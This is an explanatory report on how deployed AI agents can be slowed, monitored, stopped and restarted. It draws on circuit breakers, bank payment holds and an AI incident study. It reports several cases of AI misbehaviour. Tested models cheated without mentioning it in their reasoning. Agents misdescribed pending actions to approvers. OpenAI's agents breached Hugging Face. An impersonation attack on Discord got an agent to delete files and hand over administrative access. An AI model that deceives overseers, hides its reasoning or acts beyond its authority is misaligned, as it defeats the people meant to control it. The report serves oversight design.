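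An empty field doesn't prove that a developer did no testing. Some firms may share results with customers under contract, and the index covers products only up to the end of 2025. But Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 made substantive comments. Deployers can't count on voluntary publication, so a rule should require the provider to give its business customers the results of safety tests on the complete agent, including how well the stop function worked, and to update those results when the model changes.

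### Logs for the investigator

Investigators need a stored record of what happened because they start work after the screens have gone blank. Flight data recorders are a good model. Those on the 737 MAX separately stored the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors, the automatic commands to the tail, and the pilots' commands. Investigators could therefore see that the sensors disagreed and tell which tail movements were automatic and which came from the pilots.

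An agent's log should separate the model's requests, the program's actions and any human decisions, with an accurate time for each. It should record which versions of the model and program were running, since a provider may have replaced them by the time anyone investigates. It should also record when each stop command was given and when it took effect, so that investigators can calculate how long the agent took to stop.

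No single firm's log is complete. Chan and colleagues suggest that the deployer's log may be more useful for understanding how a tool affects the agent's overall behaviour, and the tool provider's log for understanding the effects of the tool itself. For the payments agent, an investigator would compare the gateway's log with the bank's, which is much easier if both record the same payment reference.

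Some harms take a long time to appear. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them and decides whom to hire. Bias in its choices might be visible only after hundreds of decisions, by which time the company may have replaced the agent. The company therefore has to keep the log after it stops using the agent. A sensible retention period would depend on how long errors take to appear, perhaps weeks for duplicate payments and years for hiring.

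Detailed logs create their own risk. An agent that handles someone's email and finances records much of that person's life, and an employer or government could misuse that record. Chan and colleagues suggest giving each party only as much detail as its purpose requires. A regulator studying trends might get totals, a researcher might get records without names, and an investigator who shows a need might get full records of one incident. The deployer could also log every payment in full but only summarize harmless steps such as reading a web page.

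The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but rule-writers will want more technical detail on what to log. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, went to national standards bodies as a draft in 2025. Anyone citing it should check whether a final edition is out and name the edition, because drafts can change.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

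Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In the payments example, this text might reveal that the model had noticed a change in a supplier's bank details and decided to pay anyway, which the payment alone would not show. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring the text for signs of intended misbehaviour, alongside other safety methods. It also warns that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

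The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that frontier models tested by UK AISI often did not mention their cheating in their written reasoning. In some runs, though, a model considered whether a step counted as cheating and then took it. An overseer who reads such reasoning has good reason to pause the agent, but reasoning that looks innocent is much weaker evidence that the agent is behaving well.

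This source of visibility is also shrinking. In May 2026, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews and concluded that existing oversight methods largely worked, but that their foundations were likely to erode. By December, the institute's tests showed this happening. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they had expected.

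Developers have reached similar conclusions. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better prediction of text, a basic aim of training, to better reasoning without a written chain of thought. It predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent. The change may already affect products. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra reasons less in visible text than earlier models. OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper, which asked developers to report such changes.

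A rule should therefore treat written reasoning as a useful extra and never as the only way to see what a system is doing. Providers should tell deployers when an update changes how much reasoning a model writes, because a monitor that relies on that reasoning could become less effective without any visible fault. The payments agent's gateway avoids this problem by comparing payments with purchase orders, which works whether or not the model writes out its reasoning.

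## Setting delays and speed limits

Comparing payments with purchase orders can reveal a problem, but an AI system making 20 payments a minute may have sent much of the money by then. A mandatory slowdown gives people time to act. Stock exchanges, banks and road regulators all use slowdowns, and their experience can help in deciding which kind to require and how long it should last.

### Four kinds of slowdown

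| Slowdown | Example | What it buys | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate cap | The payments agent makes at most 2 payments a minute | A smaller loss for each minute a fault lasts | Correct work slows down too |
| Hold | Each payment waits 20 minutes before it leaves | Time to cancel | No help if the fault shows only after release |
| Threshold halt | The agent pauses when 5 of its last 100 payments don't match | Time to reassess | Misses faults that don't affect the measure |
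| Operating limit | A driverless car may use city streets but not freeways | Fewer errors where they would do the most harm | The work may move somewhere that is also risky |

One system can have several delays and speed limits at once. A prompt that makes a user think before accepting a system's advice is a different tool, because it slows the person rather than the system.

### How US stock markets halt

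On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6 per cent. US exchanges responded in 1988 with "circuit breakers", which halt trading automatically when an index falls too far. The present rules compare the S&P 500, an index of 500 companies, with its previous day's close every second. A fall of 7 per cent stops trading in all US shares and share options for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, and neither can start at or after 3:25 p.m.

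The exchanges needed several attempts to find these numbers, according to the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The first triggers were fixed numbers of points. The lower one was 250 points, which in 1988 was a fall of 12 per cent. By October 1997 the exchanges had raised it to 350, but share prices had risen so much that 350 points was a fall of only 4.54 per cent. On 27 October the market hit that trigger, reopened after half an hour and kept falling until it hit the second trigger, at 550 points, and closed for the day.

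The exchanges switched to percentage thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 in 1998. These were too high to halt trading during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9 per cent in 13 minutes and rebounded within minutes. Some shares traded as low as one cent. The exchanges lowered the thresholds to their present levels in 2012, and regulators approved separate limits for individual shares.

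Two of these corrections apply directly to AI systems. First, a threshold should usually be a proportion, such as five wrong payments in the last 100, because a fixed limit of five a day becomes too strict as an agent's workload grows. Second, a company should measure the error rate for each part of the work as well as the overall rate, because a fault that affects only one supplier could ruin every payment to that supplier while barely changing the overall rate.

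The shortest halt also shrank, from an hour in 1988 to 30 minutes in 1996 and 15 minutes in 2012. The exchanges justified the 1996 cut by citing better technology for handling a rush of orders. The right length of halt for an AI system will probably also shrink as its overseers get better tools, so a rule that sets the length should also set when someone has to review it.

The 7 per cent halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. Trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped on time, but the futures exchange CME had to halt its related contracts by hand, which took about a minute each time. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays. A company that pauses one AI agent but leaves a connected one running for another minute would have the same problem.

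The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. Prices moved less from second to second soon after trading resumed, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But the group consisted of exchange representatives and advisers from trading and investment firms, and it could not observe the same days without a halt. On all four days, the index later fell below its level when trading stopped. A halt is supposed to give traders time to reassess, and they may reasonably decide that shares are worth less, so these further falls don't necessarily mean the halts failed.

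### Does an approaching halt speed up selling?

A trader who expects a trading halt has a reason to sell before it starts. If enough traders do this, their selling pushes prices towards the threshold that triggers the halt, which economists call the magnet effect.

The usual cautionary example is the stock market circuit breaker that China introduced in January 2016. It halted trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5 per cent and for the rest of the day when it fell 7 per cent. It was triggered on 4 and 7 January, and the authorities dropped it within days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed the process by which trading settles on a price, and contributed to volatility and speculation.

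Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, used a mathematical model to compare a market with and without a breaker. With a breaker, prices swung much more sharply and trading surged as prices neared the threshold, which made a halt more likely. Market data supported these predictions. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found a related effect in a small group of shares that were rising towards their own daily price ceilings while the market collapsed. By one measure, the pull of the ceiling grew six-fold when the market index came within 3 per cent of a general halt.

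The evidence from March 2020 suggests the opposite. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the US halts. The MWCB Working Group also saw no magnet effect at 7 or 13 per cent. It noted that the index fell 6.07 per cent on 11 March and then rose again.

Those four halts are a weak test, though. Three came within six minutes of the opening bell, one of them just a second after it, so traders had almost no time to see the threshold approaching. Both bodies also represent exchanges that run such halts.

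The size of the effect probably depends on how the halts are designed. In China, the threshold for closing the market was only two percentage points beyond the threshold for a short pause, so a trader who had sat through the first halt had good reason to sell as soon as it ended. The US thresholds in 1997 were also close together, and the consensus afterwards was that this may have added to the selling. The current US thresholds are further apart.

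Something similar could happen with an AI system if its users can see a halt coming. Suppose the payments agent stops for the night once it has paid out €200,000. Staff who know this may push their own payments through first and check them less carefully. If signs of error triggered the halt instead, staff would gain nothing by hurrying. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* similarly suggests triggering market halts by volatility instead of price level, which its model predicts would weaken the magnet effect.

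### A delay of 350 microseconds

A delay can be useful even if it is far too short to give a person time to react. The American stock exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a coil of fibre-optic cable that delays them by 350 microseconds, about a thousandth of the time it takes to blink. The coil protects IEX's customers from high-speed traders who learn of a price change elsewhere and try to trade at IEX's old price. While the traders' orders travel through the coil, IEX can update the prices of certain orders already waiting on the exchange.

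IEX phased in its delay alphabetically by share symbol, so Hu (2018), in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, could compare shares that had the delay with shares that did not yet have it. Trading costs fell on average. Zhu (2022) also found that IEX's delay improved the market overall, but that a similar delay at the NYSE American exchange made little difference.

*Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) helps explain why some delays achieve little. Participants traded in a laboratory market and could pay for faster technology. Delaying some orders but not others cut their spending on speed by only 20 per cent on average. Delaying everyone's orders equally did not change their spending, because being faster than the others was still worth just as much.

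For an AI system, this means whatever checks an action must be able to work while the action waits. If the payments gateway held every payment for 20 seconds but the comparison with purchase orders also started 20 seconds late, the company would gain nothing. An automated check may need only a second, so a company could hold every payment for that long and hold only those that fail the check for longer.

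### Holding a suspicious bank payment

British banks can hold a payment if they suspect fraud. In an authorised push payment scam, a fraudster persuades the victim to send the money, so the bank receives a genuine instruction from its customer. UK consumers lost £460 million to these scams in 2023.

UK banks previously had to complete most payments by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024 they have been able to take up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. The government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters* describes this as an extra 72 hours to investigate and "break the spell" of the fraudster.

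The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) limits how banks may use the time:

- The suspicion needs an objective factual basis. An unusual payment justifies an initial inquiry, but is not necessarily suspicious.
- The bank should use the delay to contact the customer or someone else who can help, such as the police, and it should last no longer than that takes.
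- The bank has to tell the customer about the delay.
- It has to cover any interest or charges that the delay directly causes, such as a late fee on a credit card, but not wider losses such as a missed investment.

This is a good model for holds on AI agents because it affects few payments and gives the bank a reason to finish quickly. It is less clear about what happens when time runs out. Some firms asked what to do if they were still suspicious after four days but had learned nothing new. The Financial Conduct Authority replied that the delay does not change the ordinary conditions for refusing a payment. A rule for AI agents should set a default for when the hold expires. A large payment to an unknown account should probably lapse if nobody has reviewed it. Wages may have to go out even without review, because employees could miss their rent.

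Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of the longer hold. The closest is Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which studied a separate requirement, also from October 2024, that payment firms reimburse most victims. It found that the monthly value of scams sent through the UK's main instant-payment system was about 21 per cent lower than in 2023. Firms listed payment holds among the measures they had strengthened, along with monitoring, customer warnings and specialist fraud teams. But the evaluation did not cover the delay law, so the 21 per cent fall does not measure the effect of holds.

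The evaluation suggests that liability matters. Receiving banks, which had generally paid nothing before, became liable for half of each reimbursement. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming scam money reduced them by between 52 and 94 per cent, while the five with the lowest rates reduced theirs by at most 23 per cent. Some of the difference may be chance, since unusually high rates tend to fall anyway. Still, a firm that pays for missed fraud has a much better reason to investigate during a hold than one that doesn't.

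### Keeping driverless cars off freeways

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), three cars had entered an active construction zone on Highway 101, where workers and equipment were at risk. Another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt and no cars collided.

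Waymo's city service continued after California banned its cars from freeways. Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV added a restriction to the company's existing permit. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the department can limit where a company's cars drive, their speed, their number and the weather they operate in. If the DMV could only suspend the whole permit, it would have had to either stop every ride or let the freeway service continue.

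An operating limit like this makes sense because errors at higher speeds can do much more harm. A car at 65 mph has almost seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph, and needs much more road to stop. Covering whole freeways was also sensible, because a ban limited to construction zones would have relied on the cars to recognise those zones, and their ability to do so was in doubt.

The DMV had already tried milder measures, and said the Highway 101 incident happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo had also paused freeway rides in several cities in May to improve how its cars handled construction zones. Before the cars can return, Waymo must now provide evidence that they can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Requiring evidence is better than setting a fixed period, which could end with the fault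 still there.

The order also has limits, because city streets have construction zones too and a car kept off the freeway may spend longer among pedestrians and cyclists. The DMV should therefore track injuries on city streets as well as progress on the freeway problem.

California's emergency geofences are a much faster kind of operating limit. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that officials can electronically ask a company to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. That may be fast enough to clear the way for an approaching fire engine, but not to protect someone already in a car's path.

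### Choosing the length

A drafter or deployer can work out how long a hold should last in six steps:

1. Name the fault the hold is for, and the sign that would reveal it before the action takes effect. If there is no such sign, choose another measure.
2. Measure the time to stop in drills and past incidents. Use a slow case, such as a night or a holiday, instead of the average.
3. Add the time staff need to cancel the actions that are waiting.
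4. Ask the people affected how long the work can wait and what waiting costs them.
5. If the work can't wait long enough, speed up detection, hold only the riskiest actions or add a rate cap.
6. Decide who can release an action early, and what happens if the hold ends before anyone has checked.

For the payments agent, mismatches with purchase orders are visible before release. The time to stop is 16 minutes, and if staff need another 4 to cancel the queue, the hold should be 20 minutes. A shorter hold still helps, because only payments that leave before the stop cause a loss. For any hold no longer than the time to stop, the calculation is:

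exposure = loss per minute × (time to stop − hold)

| Hold | Exposure at €2,500 a minute |
|---|---|
| None | €40,000 |
| 5 minutes | €27,500 |
| 10 minutes | €15,000 |
| 15 minutes | €2,500 |
| 20 minutes | None |

These figures hold only if stopping the agent also freezes the queue. Otherwise, the 80 wrong payments already waiting will still go out on schedule, and the company will lose the full €40,000.

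If nobody responds to an alarm at night for an hour, and the other times stay the same, a 20-minute hold is too short to contain the fault. The company would lose €2,500 for every minute beyond the hold that it took to stop the system. The company could make the hold longer at night, when few suppliers are waiting for their money.

The hold does not reduce the loss if the first sign of trouble is a complaint from a payee. Suppose a supplier calls 10 minutes after a wrong payment leaves. With no hold, the company stops the agent 16 minutes after the fault begins. With a 20-minute hold, the first wrong payment leaves 20 minutes later, so the complaint and the stop also come 20 minutes later. By then, 16 minutes' worth of wrong payments have gone out. The company loses €40,000 in both cases, and the hold also delays every correct payment.

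A rate cap still helps in that situation. At 2 payments a minute, the exposure falls from €40,000 to €4,000. To choose a cap, the company can start from the loss it could bear:

payments per minute = acceptable loss ÷ (share wrong × loss per wrong payment × time to stop)

With an acceptable loss of €10,000, the cap is 5 payments a minute if a quarter are wrong, but 1.25 if all of them are. A cautious company would use the lower cap, because it can't know in advance what share of payments a fault will affect.

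The cap saves less if staff notice a fault only after a certain number of errors. In the original example, the agent makes 50 wrong payments in the 10 minutes before anyone detects the fault. If it takes 50 wrong payments for someone to notice, an agent capped at 2 payments a minute will run for 100 minutes before detection and lose the same €25,000. It will lose another €1,500 while staff decide what to do and halt it, for a total of €26,500. The cap then saves about a third of the original €40,000 loss instead of nine-tenths.

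The last step is to work out whether the delay is worthwhile. If the agent makes 250,000 payments a year and has one such fault in that time, a hold that prevents the whole loss saves 16 cents a payment. A 20-minute wait does almost no harm when an invoice isn't due for a month, so the hold is clearly worthwhile. It would not be worthwhile for, say, emergency grants to people with nowhere to sleep, unless the company could hold only the suspicious ones.

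### What delays cost

A rate cap can cause long delays. A run of 2,400 payments takes two hours at 20 a minute and 20 hours at 2 a minute. Some of those payments will be urgent, so a rule needs a way to bypass the delay that isn't easy to abuse. Fraudsters often claim that a payment is urgent, and a faulty request from the agent might also be marked urgent. A second employee could release an urgent payment after phoning the payee on a number the company already had.

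Work can also move to channels without a delay. UK losses from international payment scams, which the reimbursement requirement doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, although they were already growing before the requirement. Frontier Economics could not determine how much of either increase the requirement had caused. If it caused all of the international increase, its estimated net benefit would fall from £17–29 million a year to between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. That range already allows for further savings that had not yet appeared in the data.

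The same thing can happen inside a company. Staff who find the hold irritating may pay a supplier with a company card, because nobody checks card payments against purchase orders. The company should count the payments made by each route before and after it introduces a delay. If card payments jump, the hold is probably too long or too broad.

Competition pressures firms to remove delays altogether. Firms told the Financial Conduct Authority that when they refuse a payment, a customer who trusts the fraudster may send the money through another provider. An AI provider with a slower agent could lose customers in the same way. A voluntary delay is particularly hard to sustain because the firm bears the burden every day, while the fault it guards against may not happen for years. US stock exchanges avoid most of this pressure by halting together, so none of them gains trade by staying open. A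 regulator can do the same by setting a minimum delay for every firm that offers the same service. It can allow a shorter delay for any firm that shows it can detect and stop faults sooner.

### Proposals for AI agents

The most prominent calls in 2026 to slow AI down concern its development. Perez discusses one of them, made in September by the heads of leading AI companies. The Singapore Consensus by Bengio and colleagues is closer to the subject, but none of its ten principles for managing agents is itself a speed limit or a waiting period. California's PAUSE Act deals with companion chatbots, which raise different problems from agents that can spend money.

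Hemingway's spending ceiling and the payments agent's permit, which expires after 100 payments, already work as threshold halts. A schedule that matches delays to particular actions is still missing. The table shows what one might look like for an office agent, with illustrative times.

| Agent's action | Slowdown | How an error could show in time |
|---|---|---|
| Routine payment to a known supplier | 20-minute hold | It doesn't match the purchase order |
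| First payment to new bank details | Hold until someone phones the supplier, then lapse after 2 business days | The supplier doesn't recognise the account |
| Email to more than 50 outsiders | 10-minute hold | The overseer receives a copy first |
| Permanent deletion of files | 30 days in a recoverable store | A colleague looks for a missing file |
| Creating further agents | At most 2 an hour | The new agents appear in the inventory |

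The times vary so much because some errors take longer to notice than others. A program can check a purchase order in a second, but a colleague may not look for a missing file for weeks. The 30-day hold on deletions would also have helped the user whose drive Antigravity wiped, provided the agent could not empty or bypass the store of deleted files.

Even that delay needs an exception when a customer has asked the company to erase their personal data. Keeping the data for another month may itself harm the customer, so an employee should be able to confirm the deletion and complete it early.

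## Deciding who may stop and restart a system, and on what evidence

A 20-minute hold gives staff time to act, but they can easily spend it working out who has the authority to stop the system. An organisation should decide that in advance, along with how strong the evidence must be and what must happen before the system restarts.

### Who may stop a system

| Who may stop it | When this works best | Main weakness |
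|---|---|---|
| Anyone present | The hazard is plain to see and stopping is harmless | Pranks and mistakes |
| A trained operator | The shutdown has to follow a sequence | Someone else may see the danger first |
| The provider | The same fault affects many customers | It earns money while the system runs |
| A public authority | The firm can't or won't stop the system | It often learns of the danger late |
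| An automatic device | The fault moves faster than people can | It reacts only to what it measures |

Letting anyone stop a system can lead to misuse and delay. Greater Anglia, a British train operator, counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, according to figures cited by Perez. On current carriages, the alarm applies the brakes only if the train is at a platform. Between stations it alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. This is sensible, since a tunnel is a bad place to stop. But at Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm and saw little or no response, so about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. Anyone who presses a button that only sends a request therefore needs an immediate answer.

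Industrial plants have a different problem, because the worker who notices a leak may not know how to shut the unit down safely. US federal law gives that worker only a right to refuse dangerous work. California went further after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, in force since October 2017, lets any employee, including a contractor's, recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a process safety hazard, and lets the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. The employer must document the recommendations and the shutdowns, so there is a record if an operator ignores a recommendation.

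This split would suit many AI systems that are risky to stop. An accounts clerk or a supplier may well notice a faulty agent before its overseer does, and either should be able to recommend a stop to someone who can order it. A drafter should add a deadline for answering the recommendation. The refinery rule sets a deadline only for written hazard reports, and its 30 days would be far too long in an emergency. Where a pause does little harm, as with the payments agent, any member of the team can have the power to order it.

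Household equipment needs a simpler arrangement. Perez imagines an AI agent that lets an oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account on the system. He would require the maker to fit a marked manual control that anyone can use without a password or technical knowledge.

A provider can stop a faulty model for all its customers at once. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, after it began producing racist posts. But when several firms each control part of a system, one of them may have to persuade the rest. Antivirus firms, internet registries and service providers worked together against the Conficker worm, a malicious program that began spreading between computers in November 2008. One participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Firms that run an agent together should therefore agree by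 contract who will stop what, and how quickly.

Public authorities' powers to stop dangerous operations vary widely. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the site, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to do it. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by its own order three days after the second crash, before anyone had established the cause. China had grounded the aircraft two days earlier.

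A public stop can also be too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked what it called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another to the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An order to stop AI systems should identify which ones share the fault, although an authority facing a fast-moving danger may have to start broadly and narrow the order later.

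An automatic device can act before any of these people, and some aircraft already have software that can override the pilots. After acting, the device should call a person to judge whether the reading that triggered it made sense.

### Checking that a stop order is genuine

A system that stops for anyone who sounds authoritative is easy to hijack. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) tested this on an AI agent that took instructions through the messaging service Discord. A researcher changed their display name to match that of the agent's owner. In the channel where the two had already been talking, the agent refused the researcher because the user ID, which doesn't change, was not the owner's. But when the researcher opened a new private channel under the same false name, the agent complied with requests to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over administrative access.

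Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions as a partial solution. The agent would still have to make the comparison, and agents can be bad at checking identity even when they try. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a paper on how people authorise agents' actions, describes two more cases from the same study. In one, two agents correctly distrusted an email, then asked the owner's possibly compromised Discord account to confirm that it was genuine. In the other, an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset and then "double-checked", but both answers came from the stranger who had made the request.

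The check should therefore use a channel that the person giving the order doesn't control, such as a company login or a call to a known number. Like the stop itself, the check should happen outside the agent. Perez argues that an agent should not be able to decide whether a valid stop command binds it. For the payments agent, the gateway can run the check.

A system that checks who gave an order can still carry out the wrong one if the order changes afterwards. *Approve What, Exactly?* cites released products that ran a different action from the one a person had approved, and reports of agents misdescribing a pending action to the approver. A stop screen should therefore use the gateway's records to describe what will stop, and the gateway should stop exactly what the screen describes.

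Strict checks can cause delays in an emergency, so their strictness should depend on how much damage a false order could do. The stranger on Discord obtained a shutdown, a deletion and a transfer of control, but an emergency stop should include only the shutdown. A false pause of the payments agent costs only about €2,000, so an ordinary staff login is enough. Deleting files, changing administrators and restarting the agent should require two people and stronger proof of identity. Staff should also investigate repeated unexplained pauses, since an attacker may want the agent stopped.

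### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose a system has one dangerous event in 10,000 hours, or about 14 months of continuous running, and its monitor catches 99 per cent of dangerous events but raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of safe hours. Over 10,000 hours, staff can expect about one real alarm and 100 false ones.

| Monitor | Real alarms in 10,000 hours | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
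|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.99 | 100 | 1 in 102 |
| Catches 99.9 per cent of events | 1.00 | 100 | 1 in 101 |
| False alarms in 0.1 per cent of hours | 0.99 | 10 | 1 in 11 |
| Original monitor plus an equally accurate, independent check | 0.98 | 1 | 1 in 2 |

Catching more events barely changes the odds that an alarm is real, because the monitor already catches nearly all of them. Reducing false alarms helps much more. A second check is often the easiest way to do this, but it has to be independent, because two monitors that read the same faulty log will tend to make the same mistakes.

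The right response to an alarm depends on how likely the fault is to be real and how much damage it could do. Halting the payments agent before checking is worthwhile only if the chance of a real fault is above 16 per cent. After one alarm the chance is one in 102, so staff should check first. If an independent check also indicates a fault, the chance rises to about one in two, and they should halt the agent. A chemical plant might reasonably shut down on the first alarm, because an explosion could cost thousands of times as much as a lost day's production.

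Actual monitors can be much less accurate than the one in this example. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 in ten trials with 40 simulated attacks designed to be hard to detect. The monitoring never caught half of them and caught only eight every time. Ordinary faults may be easier to spot, but an overseer still shouldn't treat a lack of alerts as proof that nothing is wrong.

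A monitor has to follow a sequence of actions to catch an agent that drifts from its task in small steps. Perez cites one test in which a monitor of this kind caught about 95 per cent of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If an agent takes a step every second, that gives less than four seconds' warning on average, so the monitor would have to pause the agent automatically.

### A deadline for explaining an alarm

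Staff who receive mostly false alarms can get used to letting the system run while they investigate. OpenAI changed that default after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company's automated monitors must now alert staff within half an hour of detecting worrying behaviour. Staff then have another half-hour to show the alarm is false. If they can't, they must pause the training run or evaluation at once.

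The dates of the attack show why a deadline would have helped. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the first recovered action to 02:28 UTC on 9 July. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access about two and a half days later, on 13 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*.

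According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, the new rule could have stopped the agents before the breach. But OpenAI overhauled its response system after studying this attack, so the system's ability to catch it is only weak evidence that it would catch a different one.

A fast system can also do a lot in an hour. The attack involved about 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour on average. OpenAI says it aims for fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues, which would remove the wait for human reviewers. For less severe alarms, a deadline seems a good compromise. If staff can dismiss 95 of the 100 false alarms in the earlier example, the system pauses needlessly only five times in 14 months.

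The deadline gives hurried staff a reason to call an alarm false. A rule should require them to record their evidence for each alarm they dismiss, and someone outside the team should check a sample. The rule should also specify what happens if nobody answers an alarm. Under OpenAI's rule, that should lead to a pause.

### What stopped AI systems in recorded incidents

Perez studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. He began with 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026 and set aside 80 to develop his questions. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then classified the other 1,400, each without access to the other's answers. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

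In 972 of these cases, or about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Perez did not count withdrawing a system after the harm was complete as a stop. For example, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child in 2016 and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but the case still counts as one in which nothing stopped the system.

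Something did stop the system in the other 241 incidents:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A built-in technical stop | 32 |

Built-in switches therefore account for only 13 per cent of the stops. They may still be important, because people are unlikely to report an accident that a switch prevented.

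Perez also asked whether a stop had been possible in the 972 incidents without one. In 340 of them, a stop was available but nobody used it. The other 632 lacked something needed for a stop, which he classified as legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and technology in 126. He found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible in principle.

The balance was very different for physical harm:

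| Type of harm | Missing authority | Missing technology |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is an example of missing authority. Courts could have stopped using it, but no institution had the job of reviewing and suspending it. For agents, meaning systems that act by themselves over many steps, including cars and robots as well as software, the technology to stop them was missing in 30 cases and the authority in only five. Rules for agents should therefore require a working stop before they specify who may use it.

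The more autonomous a system was, the more likely it was to be stopped. The share stopped was 18 per cent for systems that don't act by themselves, 23 per cent for those that assist a human decision and 32 per cent for agents. Perez can't tell whether this is because people watch autonomous systems more warily or because those systems pose greater risks. Only two incidents involved a system resisting a stop. In one of them, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer.

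The study has serious limits. The database contains only reported incidents and over-represents visible harms such as deepfakes, so the 80 per cent figure is not an estimate for all AI failures. The models' answers were also only moderately reliable. They agreed in 80 per cent of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60 per cent on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed the answers in five.

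The finding that most systems kept running seems fairly robust. Perez generally decided unclear cases against his own argument, and deciding them the other way would raise the figure to about 86 per cent. Among the 677 incidents that both models classified identically, the figure was 83 per cent.

The split between authority and technology is much less certain, because Perez instructed the models to treat deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as cases of missing legal authority. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 authority cases. Leaving out those 249 would reduce authority's share from 80 to 67 per cent. Counting them as missing technology would reduce it to 41 per cent and reverse the main result. The rule hardly affects the finding for agents, but that finding is based on only 35 cases.

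### When a system may run again

Restarting should normally take more authority than stopping, since a mistaken restart repeats the harm. But if every restart needs a committee's approval, staff will hesitate to stop the system. A sensible rule lets the overseer restart it after showing that the alarm was false, but requires a second, independent person's approval if the fault was real or nobody can explain the alarm.

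Before anyone repairs the system, staff should copy the logs and the agent's memory and settings, and record the model version, because an update could erase the evidence of what went wrong. California's refinery rule requires an investigation to begin within 48 hours of a major incident or near miss. The investigators must look for underlying causes, including management failures, and normally report within 90 days. They must also recommend interim measures to prevent a repeat until permanent repairs are complete.

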